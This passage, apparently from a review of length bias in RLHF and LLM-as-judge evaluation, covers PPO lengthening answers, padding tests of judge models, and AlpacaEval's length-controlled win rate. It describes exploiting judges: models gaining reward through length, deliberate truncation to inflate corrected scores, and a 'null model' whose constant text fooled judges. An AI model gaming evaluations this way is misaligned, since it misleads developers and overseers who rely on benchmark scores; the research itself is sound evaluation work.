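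PPO does not always lengthen answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons about harmlessness, its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), because a short refusal is often the safest response. PPO with this reward did not lengthen answers. Answers can also grow longer without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on the comparisons, raised average length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the same tendency on two datasets of human feedback.

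### Attempts to prevent the growth

Singhal and colleagues first changed PPO while keeping the same reward models. They tripled the penalty for diverging from the starting model, added a length penalty to the reward, left out answers above a length limit, or rescaled the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. The length penalty failed on WebGPT and Stack because the reward stopped improving, and leaving out long answers failed on Stack and RLCD. In all the other runs, answers still grew longer than the SFT model's and scored lower than standard PPO's.

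A panel of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which tend to prefer longer answers, judged the answers to 500 held-out prompts per setting. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards reduced the average length from standard PPO's 230 tokens to 128, and the annotators still preferred these answers to standard PPO's 49% of the time. The roughly 100 extra tokens from standard PPO had raised the reward without a detectable gain in the annotators' preference. On Stack and RLCD, however, every working change to PPO lost to the standard version, with win rates of 41% to 46%.

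They then changed the comparisons used to train the reward models, in three ways:

- Length balancing removes pairs until the preferred answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount.
- Confidence-based truncation keeps only the half of the pairs on which an earlier reward model was least confident in either direction.
- Data augmentation adds pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question counts as better than a preferred answer to a different question.

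The table gives each reward model's agreement with held-out labels, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Truncated | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

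On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length but left the reward model barely better than chance, so it had little besides length to rely on. Some loss of agreement is expected because the held-out labels still favour longer answers. On Stack, the balanced reward model remained useful. PPO with it produced shorter answers than the SFT model, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. PPO with the augmented reward model did about as well on Stack (58%), with answers as long as before. The Stack results therefore show that a model can improve without writing longer answers, even when the judges favour length. Neither method beat standard PPO in the other two settings.

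### Rewarding length alone

Finally, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / N − 1|.

The reward is highest when an answer has N tokens, and they set N to 156 for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They kept the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. For comparison, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table shows how often the simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to ordinary SFT answers, along with average lengths in tokens. The figures for standard PPO are 100% minus the SFT model's reported win rates against it.

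| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward with no information about content produced about the same gain over the SFT model as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. So such a gain, measured with these judges, is not by itself evidence that a reward model rewards better content. Showing that requires a comparison with a length-only baseline or a test on answers of equal length.

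The learned rewards may have affected more than length. In direct comparisons on Stack, the annotators preferred standard PPO to the length-only version 57% of the time, although both had done equally well against the SFT model. On WebGPT and RLCD, the length-only version won 48% of direct comparisons, too close to 50% to show a difference with 500 prompts.

The number of tokens alone does not explain the result either. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers on average than length-only PPO but a lower win rate. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, length-only PPO on RLCD produced answers of 163 tokens and a win rate of 51%. Training for length under that penalty must have changed the answers in some other way that the annotators liked. On Stack, the formula does not explain even the added length, because the SFT model already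 averaged 203 tokens and the target was 200.

The experiment also does not show whether the annotators were wrong to prefer the longer answers. Singhal and colleagues point out that these answers are often more informative. One WebGPT question asks which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before standard PPO, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then added more than 100 words of explanation, including the false claim that a magnetic force between the two metals pushes them apart. An annotator would have been right to prefer the second answer because it was correct, and most of its length was irrelevant to that.

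## Testing model judges with padded and longer answers, 2023 to 2026

In Singhal and colleagues' last experiment, simulated annotators favoured answers from a model trained only to reach a target length, but those answers may also have contained more useful information. A researcher can rule out this explanation by lengthening an answer without adding anything useful and asking a judge to compare the two versions. Papers on model judges usually call a preference for the longer version verbosity bias.

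### Repeated lists

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions. They selected 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list with no new information. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

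Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 pairs (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on only 2 (8.7%). With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 1% to 28% for GPT-4 and 72% to 99% for the other two, but they do not overlap.

The test isolates padding well because the padded answer contains everything in the original and nothing new. Neither extra information nor a difference in skill between two models can explain a preference for it. The judges also declared a tie whenever they compared two identical answers, so a habit of always picking a winner does not explain their failures. The wording and order of the answers may have had smaller effects. Judges may have liked GPT-4's wording of the list better than the original wording. In another test in the same paper, Claude-v1 favoured the first of two similar answers in 75% of pairs and GPT-3.5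 in 50%. This habit would have raised their failure rates if the padded version often came first.

However, a repeated list is easy to notice, so GPT-4 could have rejected the padded answers for their repetition and still favoured long answers in general.

### Errors when people prefer the shorter answer

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 generally prefers longer answers. They used Vicuna 7B to generate 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, then had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did so when the difference in word count was large. The relation between length and preference varied by prompt, so a single correction for length would not suit all three. The researchers note that the longer answers may simply have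 been better.

They therefore took human choices as the standard. HH-RLHF is a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant in which a person has picked the more helpful of two responses. Saito and colleagues defined a judge's verbosity bias on such data as

P(judge errs | person preferred the shorter answer) − P(judge errs | person preferred the longer answer),

where an error is any choice that differs from the human one. This is the gap in accuracy described earlier, with human choices as the labels. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in 40. A judge agrees with them on 51 of the 60 and on 20 of the 40. Its error rates are 50% when people preferred the shorter answer and 15% when they preferred the longer one, so its bias is 0.35. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 1, and a negative value means that the judge leans towards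 shorter answers.

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, a much smaller gap than in their failure rates on repeated lists, which differed by more than 80 percentage points. GPT-4's ability to recognise repetition gave it only a modest advantage on ordinary answers.

A judge can score above zero without favouring length more than people do. The length judge in the earlier example picks the longer answer in 62% of pairs, as often as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers did, yet it scores 0.24. By the earlier estimates from AlpacaEval's data, a single crowdworker scores 0.22 and GPT-4 scores between 0.13 and 0.44, depending on its prompt. HH-RLHF has only one human choice per pair, so Saito and colleagues could not calculate what a second person would have scored. Some of GPT-4's 0.328 may come from a preference that it shares with people, combined with ordinary disagreement about individual pairs.

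The measure also does not account for how much longer one answer is than the other. Saito and colleagues recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length, because a judge can behave differently at small and large differences and still score near zero. The task also matters, and they cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-4 gave shorter summaries better scores for faithfulness and coverage when it graded them one at a time.

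### Short correct answers against longer flawed ones

Another approach is to make the longer answer worse. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct and others contained factual or language errors, with each type written in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Pairing the answers in every combination and in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowdworkers judged the answers, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

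Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, a type of rating first used in chess. As in a Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two ratings matters. A lead of D points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows the expected scores, calculated from their ratings, of three kinds of 100-word answer against a correct 50-word answer.

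| Annotator | Long and correct | Long, about three minor errors | Long, about three major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 67% | 59% | 58% |
| Experts | 68% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 65% | 21% |
| Claude-1 | 82% | 68% | 40% |

The preference for the longer correct answer is defensible, because that answer had room for more advice and the prompt for the model judges listed level of detail among the criteria. The second column is more worrying, since both models rated a longer answer with several minor errors above a short one with none. But some of these errors were slight. One answer about stress recommended ten hours of sleep and named an invented meditation teacher, which a reader could reasonably forgive in exchange for more suggestions.

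Major errors in the long answer led both models and the experts to prefer the short one. GPT-4's expected score for the long answer fell from 90% to 21%, while the crowdworkers' fell by only nine points. GPT-4 thus favoured length more strongly than the crowdworkers did, but it also responded far more to accuracy. However, Wu and Aji found explanations in which GPT-4 noticed factual errors in a long answer with major mistakes and still preferred it to the short correct one.

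These percentages are approximate because each rating combines results against all the other kinds of answer. The experts' figures are especially uncertain because their sample was small. On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed much more with Claude-1 (Cohen's kappa of 0.51) than with the crowdworkers (0.11). A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Wu and Aji suggest asking evaluators to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This improved GPT-4's evaluations, particularly of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

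### Later judges and lengthened answers

At least one judge that followed the original GPT-4 also favored longer arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes debates in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. In a tournament in which debaters had to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to debaters with larger word limits. The paper attributes this to a preference for longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones. A debater with 300 words can also present more evidence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of padding.

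One possible remedy is to let the judge reason before it decides. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with Qwen 3 4B, a small open model that can run with or without written reasoning. They took answer pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, which labels the better answer in each pair, and had another model lengthen the worse one. Qwen's average consistency, a measure of how stable its verdicts are, was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without.

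The gain from reasoning does not seem specific to length. The averages come from two parts of RewardBench, difficult chat comparisons and reasoning problems. When Jayarao and colleagues instead added an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants, reasoning raised the average on the same two parts from 84.3% to 92.8%, nearly as large an increase.

Length was still the bigger problem in the chat comparisons. Even with reasoning, Qwen's consistency was 71.9% when the worse answer was longer and 89.1% with the irrelevant sentence. On reasoning problems, the figures were 95.1% and 96.6%, perhaps because the judge could check those answers directly and relied less on length. Results from a model of this size may not apply to larger judges.

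Soumik tested larger judge models in April 2026, using the 50 pairs described earlier in which one answer expands the other without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the expansion minus the share in which it prefers the original, so a judge that rates every pair a tie scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so the first two scores are clearly positive and the last two are compatible with no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which may have raised the Gemini judges' scores but does not explain Llama's.

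All five judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time in the 25 pairs where the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one. Llama and the Gemini models therefore rewarded added text whether or not it was useful, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly rewarded it only when it was useful.

Soumik also compared nine ways to reduce bias, including detailed scoring criteria, step-by-step reasoning, several votes from the same judge and presenting each pair in both orders. None consistently lowered the preference for longer answers across the judges, but some improved agreement with people. Combining criteria, reasoning and both orders raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who looks only at agreement with people could therefore conclude that a judge has improved even though its length bias is unchanged.

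### Natural answers in 2026

A study published in June 2026 appears to contradict Soumik's results. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, evaluated 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reported verbosity bias below 0.011 for all of them. Their measure is the Pearson correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. They did not add padding to any answer. All five of Soumik's judges took part:

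| Judge | Net preference for filler (Soumik) | Correlation on natural answers (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Soumik held the facts fixed and added filler, while Norman and colleagues compared answers that differed in content, accuracy and style as well as length. A judge could favour filler and still show no correlation between length and its ratings of natural answers if the longer answers happened to be worse.

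That explanation does not fit MT-Bench well. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing evaluations, reports a strong correlation between answer length and win rate in MT-Bench's original judgments, both for GPT-4 and for people. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with 79% to 85% of the human choices that were not ties, so they should have shown much of the same correlation, whether or not the longer answers were better. If a judge picks the longer answer 62% of the time, as AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers did, the correlation between its choices and which answer is longer is 0.24. Norman and colleagues' correlation of 0.011 would mean picking the longer answer 50.6% of the time. This conversion is approximate because they used the size of the difference in length.

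Part of the discrepancy may be statistical. A win rate pools many verdicts on one model, which can make a weak relation look strong. A Pearson correlation gives great weight to a few pairs with very large differences in length and can miss a preference that levels off.

The treatment of order could matter more. Norman and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders and defined the measure in terms of answers A and B. If an analyst records the verdict by position but does not reverse the sign of the length difference when the answers swap places, a preference for longer answers counts as positive in one order and negative in the other, and the two cancel. It is unclear from the definition whether this happened, but the reported values are unusually small. With MT-Bench's 2,391 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.02, yet all 21 values are below 0.011 and most are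 below 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so their chance errors may have been similar, which could also help explain why all the values are small.

Norman and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single prompt and do not claim to have shown that the bias is gone. They also switched off built-in reasoning in seven models. Still, they conclude that validating judges no longer needs to focus on verbosity bias under standard pairwise prompts. But three of the same judges favoured filler that added no facts, which is evidence against this advice.

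The results for natural answers to medical questions were very different. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each ranked eight answers to each of 620 questions from practising physicians. As mentioned earlier, answers ranked 1.31 places higher for each doubling of length, a large difference when an answer can move at most seven places. The judges also scored each answer on five criteria, including completeness, which may have encouraged them to reward length. But when they ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, they put 91.5% of pairs in the same order as before, so the criteria are unlikely to explain most of the association between length and rank.

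The researchers had not completed their review by physicians, so they could not separate deserved gains from undeserved ones. But they cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long medical responses still received high scores when the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions. Content is less able to explain that result.

### People and models in spoken dialogue

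Fewer studies compare model judges with people. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured length preference in both, for systems that answer in speech. Evaluators heard two responses in a multi-turn conversation and picked the better one.

| Evaluator | Picked the longer response (95% interval) | Lead of longer over shorter responses |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% (53.6–59.3) | 12.9 points |
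| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% (55.2–59.0) | 14.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% (50.1–53.9) | 4.1 points |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% (56.7–60.6) | 17.3 points |

The figures do not support Du and colleagues' general conclusion that models have a substantially greater length bias than people. Only Qwen-Omni-Turbo had the 17.3-point lead, and its interval overlaps with that of the human evaluators. GPT-4o Realtime was almost level with people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer responses less than they did. Gemini also agreed with the human evaluators most often, so a judge can predict people's choices well without matching their length preference.

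Du and colleagues' comparison of human and model judges is less controlled than Wu and Aji's, in which crowdworkers and models judged the same answers. Du and colleagues matched systems with similar ratings as the evaluation went on, so people and models did not necessarily hear the same pairs. Speech may also change preferences about length, because a listener cannot skim a long response.

### Resisting padding and being neutral about length

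In a padding test, the correct verdict is that the padded answer is no better, because the added text contributes nothing. Natural answers of different lengths usually differ in content too, and a good judge should prefer a complete answer to an incomplete one, even if the complete one is longer.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the longer answer is more complete in 60 of 100 natural pairs and only adds filler in the other 40, and that judges never declare ties. In Soumik's results, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred complete answers to truncated ones 96% of the time, and its score of −0.12 on filler corresponds to picking the expanded answer 44% of the time. At those rates, it would pick the longer answer in about 75 of the 100 pairs. Llama 3.3 70B, with rates of 88% and 72%, would do so in about 82.

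On natural answers, both judges would therefore appear to have a similarly strong preference for length, although only Llama favours filler. Conversely, a judge that picked the longer answer in exactly half of these pairs would have to reject at least ten of the more complete answers. To tell whether a preference for longer natural answers is deserved, researchers need to measure how much useful information each answer contains.

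## Length-controlled AlpacaEval, 2024

Measuring the useful content of every answer is impractical for a leaderboard with more than a hundred models, so "Length-Controlled AlpacaEval", from the group behind AlpacaFarm, uses a statistical correction instead. It estimates each model's length-controlled win rate from a judge's verdicts. This is the win rate the model would have had if its answers had been as long as the reference model's.

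### From research tool to public leaderboard

The group released AlpacaEval in May 2023. It kept AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions but replaced the noisy pool of simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, because inconsistency is useful for imitating crowdworkers but not for ranking models. The group also raised the limit on answers from 300 tokens to 2,000 and used Davinci003 to generate new reference answers without the old limit. These changes gave models far more room than in AlpacaFarm to win by writing longer answers. An early version of the leaderboard carried a warning that GPT-4 and Claude might favour models with longer outputs.

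Outside developers added more than 100 models. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with Davinci003, and on 3 January 2024 the group switched to a stronger reference model. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, writes the reference answers and judges the comparisons. It outputs its verdict as a single token, and the win rate uses the probabilities of the two possible verdicts instead of counting wins and losses. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, using a single token and probabilities unexpectedly weakened the judge's preference for longer answers.

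A strong preference for longer responses remained, and until then the group had not corrected for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues explain that they changed their minds because of the public leaderboard, where AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways they probably could not exploit human biases.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested how easily length could raise a score by having six models answer the instructions under three prompts: the ordinary one, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking for the shortest answer that still contained everything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% under the ordinary prompt because it is also the reference model. Its win rate fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for detail. The concise version would have ranked below Claude 3 Opus, which scored 29.0%.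 Claude 2.1, a weaker model, also gained from the request for detail, rising from 15.7% to 24.4% and overtaking two models that had been ahead of it.

The prompts also changed the content of the answers, so not all of this swing is bias. Still, a single sentence in the prompt could change the ranking, even though people read a leaderboard score as a property of the model.

### The regression

In Dubois and colleagues' account, a model can win directly, through the quality of its answers, or indirectly, because it writes long answers and the judge favours them. They want to estimate only the direct effect. OpenAI's summarisation study had fitted a similar regression in 2020.

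For an instruction x, let m be the evaluated model, b the reference model, and d the length of m's answer minus the length of b's. The regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers m's answer as

σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x),

where σ is the logistic function used earlier for reward models and s is the standard deviation of d across instructions. The formula has three parts:

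- The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength, as in a Bradley–Terry model.
- The length term, φ · tanh(d / s), captures the effect of the difference in length. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient φ differs from model to model.
- The instruction term, (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x, allows for differences between instructions. If the reference model is especially good at coding, for example, other models will tend to lose on coding questions whatever the length of their answers.

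Once the regression is fitted, the correction itself is simple. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted result at equal length, and the average over all instructions gives

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over x of σ(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

In one hypothetical comparison, the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, there is no instruction term, and m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The sum is therefore 0.21, which corresponds to a win probability of about 55%. If the answers were equally long, the length term would be zero, the sum would be −0.4, and the probability would be about 40%. Because tanh flattens, the probability rises only to 59% for an answer two standard deviations longer and 60% for one three standard deviations longer.

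The formula preserves two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50% (identity), because the strength terms cancel, the length difference is zero, and σ(0) = 0.5. The win rates of m against b and b against m add up to 100% (symmetry), because swapping the models reverses the sign of every term, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). An analyst could add a term for lists or another feature and keep both properties, as long as that term also changes sign when the answers are swapped.

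Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the instruction values γ_x from all models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1. They then fit the remaining coefficients for each model separately, so a new submission leaves the existing scores unchanged. With 128 models and 805 instructions, they estimate 1,189 parameters from about 103,000 comparisons.

### Scores under the three prompts

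The table gives the win rates of all six models in per cent, with the raw rate before each arrow and the length-controlled rate after it. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version, which appears on the leaderboard as GPT-4 (0613).

| Model | Told to be concise | Ordinary prompt | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
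| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's score varies only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues report that the normalised standard deviation across the three prompts, which measures spread relative to the size of the scores, falls from 25% to 10%. The project's documentation gives a similar improvement, from about 21% to about 6%.

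The benefit varies by model. The gap between the highest and lowest score shrinks from 41.4 points to 9.7 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 10.9 to 0.7 for Mixtral. For Claude 2.1 it shrinks only from 15.2 to 12.1, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grows from 5.4 to 6.2, although that model's scores roughly double. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raises its score from 25.3% to 30.3%, level with GPT-4 under the ordinary prompt.

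Some of the remaining differences may reflect quality, but the correction may also be too small in some cases. It relies on variation in length among a model's own answers. If a model told to be concise writes a shorter answer than the reference model to nearly every instruction, the length term hardly varies, and it is hard to tell from the data whether the model is weak or is good but loses because its answers are short.

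### Changes in the rankings

To test whether reducing the effect of length also made AlpacaEval a better measure of quality, Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement is 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

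A correlation across 38 models of very different strength is also weak evidence that the benchmark can rank closely matched models near the top. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compared only 20 leading models and found a correlation of 0.908 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, which runs Chatbot Arena, was introducing a competing benchmark at the time. It didn't report the correlation for the uncorrected win rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether length control helps among leading models.

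LMSYS also argued that Spearman correlation is a poor measure because it ignores the uncertainty of each rank. It proposed a score that adds a point when a benchmark confidently ranks two models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, subtracts one when it confidently ranks them in the opposite order, and adds nothing when it cannot separate them. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and MT-Bench had almost the same correlation, but by this measure AlpacaEval scored 81.2% and MT-Bench, which could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs, scored 26.1%.

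The following table shows how the correction changed the positions of some models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard of 19 March 2024.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
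| Snorkel-Mistral, best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% | −7 |

Commercial models with shorter answers generally rose in the rankings, and the largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. The open models' developers may not have intended this, since training on comparisons can lengthen answers by itself, as it did with AlpacaFarm's own models.

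The correction varies by model because the coefficient φ depends on how strongly length is associated with winning for that model. Another version of GPT-4 averaged 1,365 characters, one more than Guanaco 7B, and gained nearly 15 points while Guanaco gained none. Longer answers apparently did little to help Guanaco win.

Arena-Hard, then a new LMSYS benchmark, gives a rough check on the Snorkel result. On its harder prompts, the Snorkel model without best-of-16 scored 20.7% and GPT-4 (0613) scored 37.9%. AlpacaEval's raw win rates put the Snorkel model 19 points ahead of GPT-4, and the corrected rates make them equal. By this standard, the correction moved the scores in the right direction, but perhaps not far enough. The difference in prompts and the use of best-of-16 may explain the remaining discrepancy.

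### Deliberately truncated answers

A developer could try to exploit a published formula by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best ones at full length. The model would lose nearly all the comparisons with truncated answers. Because those losses would coincide perfectly with short answers, a simple regression would attribute them to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

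Dubois and colleagues tested this with answers from GPT-4. The truncated set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. They then added weak regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, so that the model term accounts for poor results first and the length term captures only what remains. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and had no perceptible effect on ordinary models. The reduced rate is still more than three times the raw one, but truncation would not have helped GPT-4 here, because every version in the published list has a length-controlled win rate above 30% without it.

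Members of the public had suggested two other corrections. A length-balanced win rate averages a model's results on answers longer and shorter than the reference, giving each group equal weight. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across prompts | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
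| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

Length balancing is easy to manipulate because a few answers can count for half of the score. If a model truncates 800 answers and loses on all of them, but wins on five that are longer than the reference, its length-balanced win rate is 50%. Length normalisation resists truncation best, but its results no longer behave like win rates, since two opponents' scores need not add up to 100%. The differences in correlation are too small to decide between the methods, since even the larger gap between 0.94 and 0.98 is uncertain.

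### Whether the correction removes merit

The regression does not distinguish useful text from padding. Suppose a judge considers only content. In half of the comparisons, a model's answer is longer because it covers a point that the reference answer misses, and the model wins 70% of these. In the other half, the answers are equally long and the model wins 40%. The raw win rate is 55%. Ignoring the instruction term and regularisation, the length-controlled win rate is 40%, so the correction removes 15 percentage points that reflected better content.

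An experiment by LMSYS suggests this is a practical concern. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered Arena-Hard's questions under three system prompts (instructions a model receives before a conversation): its ordinary one, one to be chatty, and one to explain things in as much detail as possible. Two judges compared the answers with those of an older GPT-4.

| System prompt | Average length (tokens) | Win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Opus as judge |
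|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 328 | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Chatty | 361–375 | 23.9% | 28.5% |
| Detailed | 421 | 29.9% | 40.8% |

Chatty answers were 10% to 14% longer than ordinary ones but won hardly any more often. Detailed answers were 28% longer and gained 7 points with one judge and 13 with the other. If only length mattered, the gains should have been more even, so the judges were probably responding to the detail. The experiment did not test whether the detail was correct or useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* addresses this problem by dividing the win rate into a part that depends on the amount of information in an answer and a part that doesn't depend on length.

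Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reader wants to compare models at equal length. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a model has improved or merely become wordier, but less so for someone choosing a model to write thorough reports, who can still use the raw win rate shown on the leaderboard. The corrected win rates correlate more closely with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which is some evidence for the correction. If the judge's preference for length had mostly reflected merit that Arena voters also valued, correcting for it should have made the two rankings less alike.

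That argument depends on the voters, who also have a length preference. When LMSYS (2024) controlled Chatbot Arena's ranking for length and style in August, the ranks of several models changed noticeably. The rise to 0.98 therefore shows at most that the uncorrected judge gave length more weight than voters did, not that the right weight is zero. A partial correction might have matched the voters even better. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" and accept that its voters may favour superficial features over accuracy, but use it because it is the largest public source of human judgments.

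### A constant answer with a high score

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, exposed a different weakness. They submitted a "null model" that answered none of the instructions and always returned the same text, which they had designed to confuse the judge. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, while the highest rate that AlpacaEval's maintainers had verified for any model was 57.5%.

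Most of this result comes from the judge, because the null model's raw win rate was already 76.9%. Adjusting for length cannot fix verdicts that are wrong for other reasons, and the same approach also earned top scores on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. But length control made the error worse, because the regression added almost ten points to compensate for the constant text's brevity. It makes little sense to estimate how the text would have done at the length of the reference answers when it has nothing to do with the instructions.

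Anyone who read the answers in such a crude submission would see that they were all the same. But AlpacaEval's maintainers verify results only on request and only for models in the top five, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined developer could produce less obvious text. Self-praise alone was not enough to mislead the judge in their tests. Constant answers that contained nothing else won less than 1% of comparisons.

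The correction leaves other biases in place, including preferences for lists and for a judge's own style. Dubois and colleagues checked for the preference for a judge's own style by having GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. All three produced the same ranking, but their scores differed. Mistral Large had a win rate of 45.5% when it judged itself and 28.2% when Claude 3 Opus judged it. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions and with one judge prompt.

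### Use since 2024

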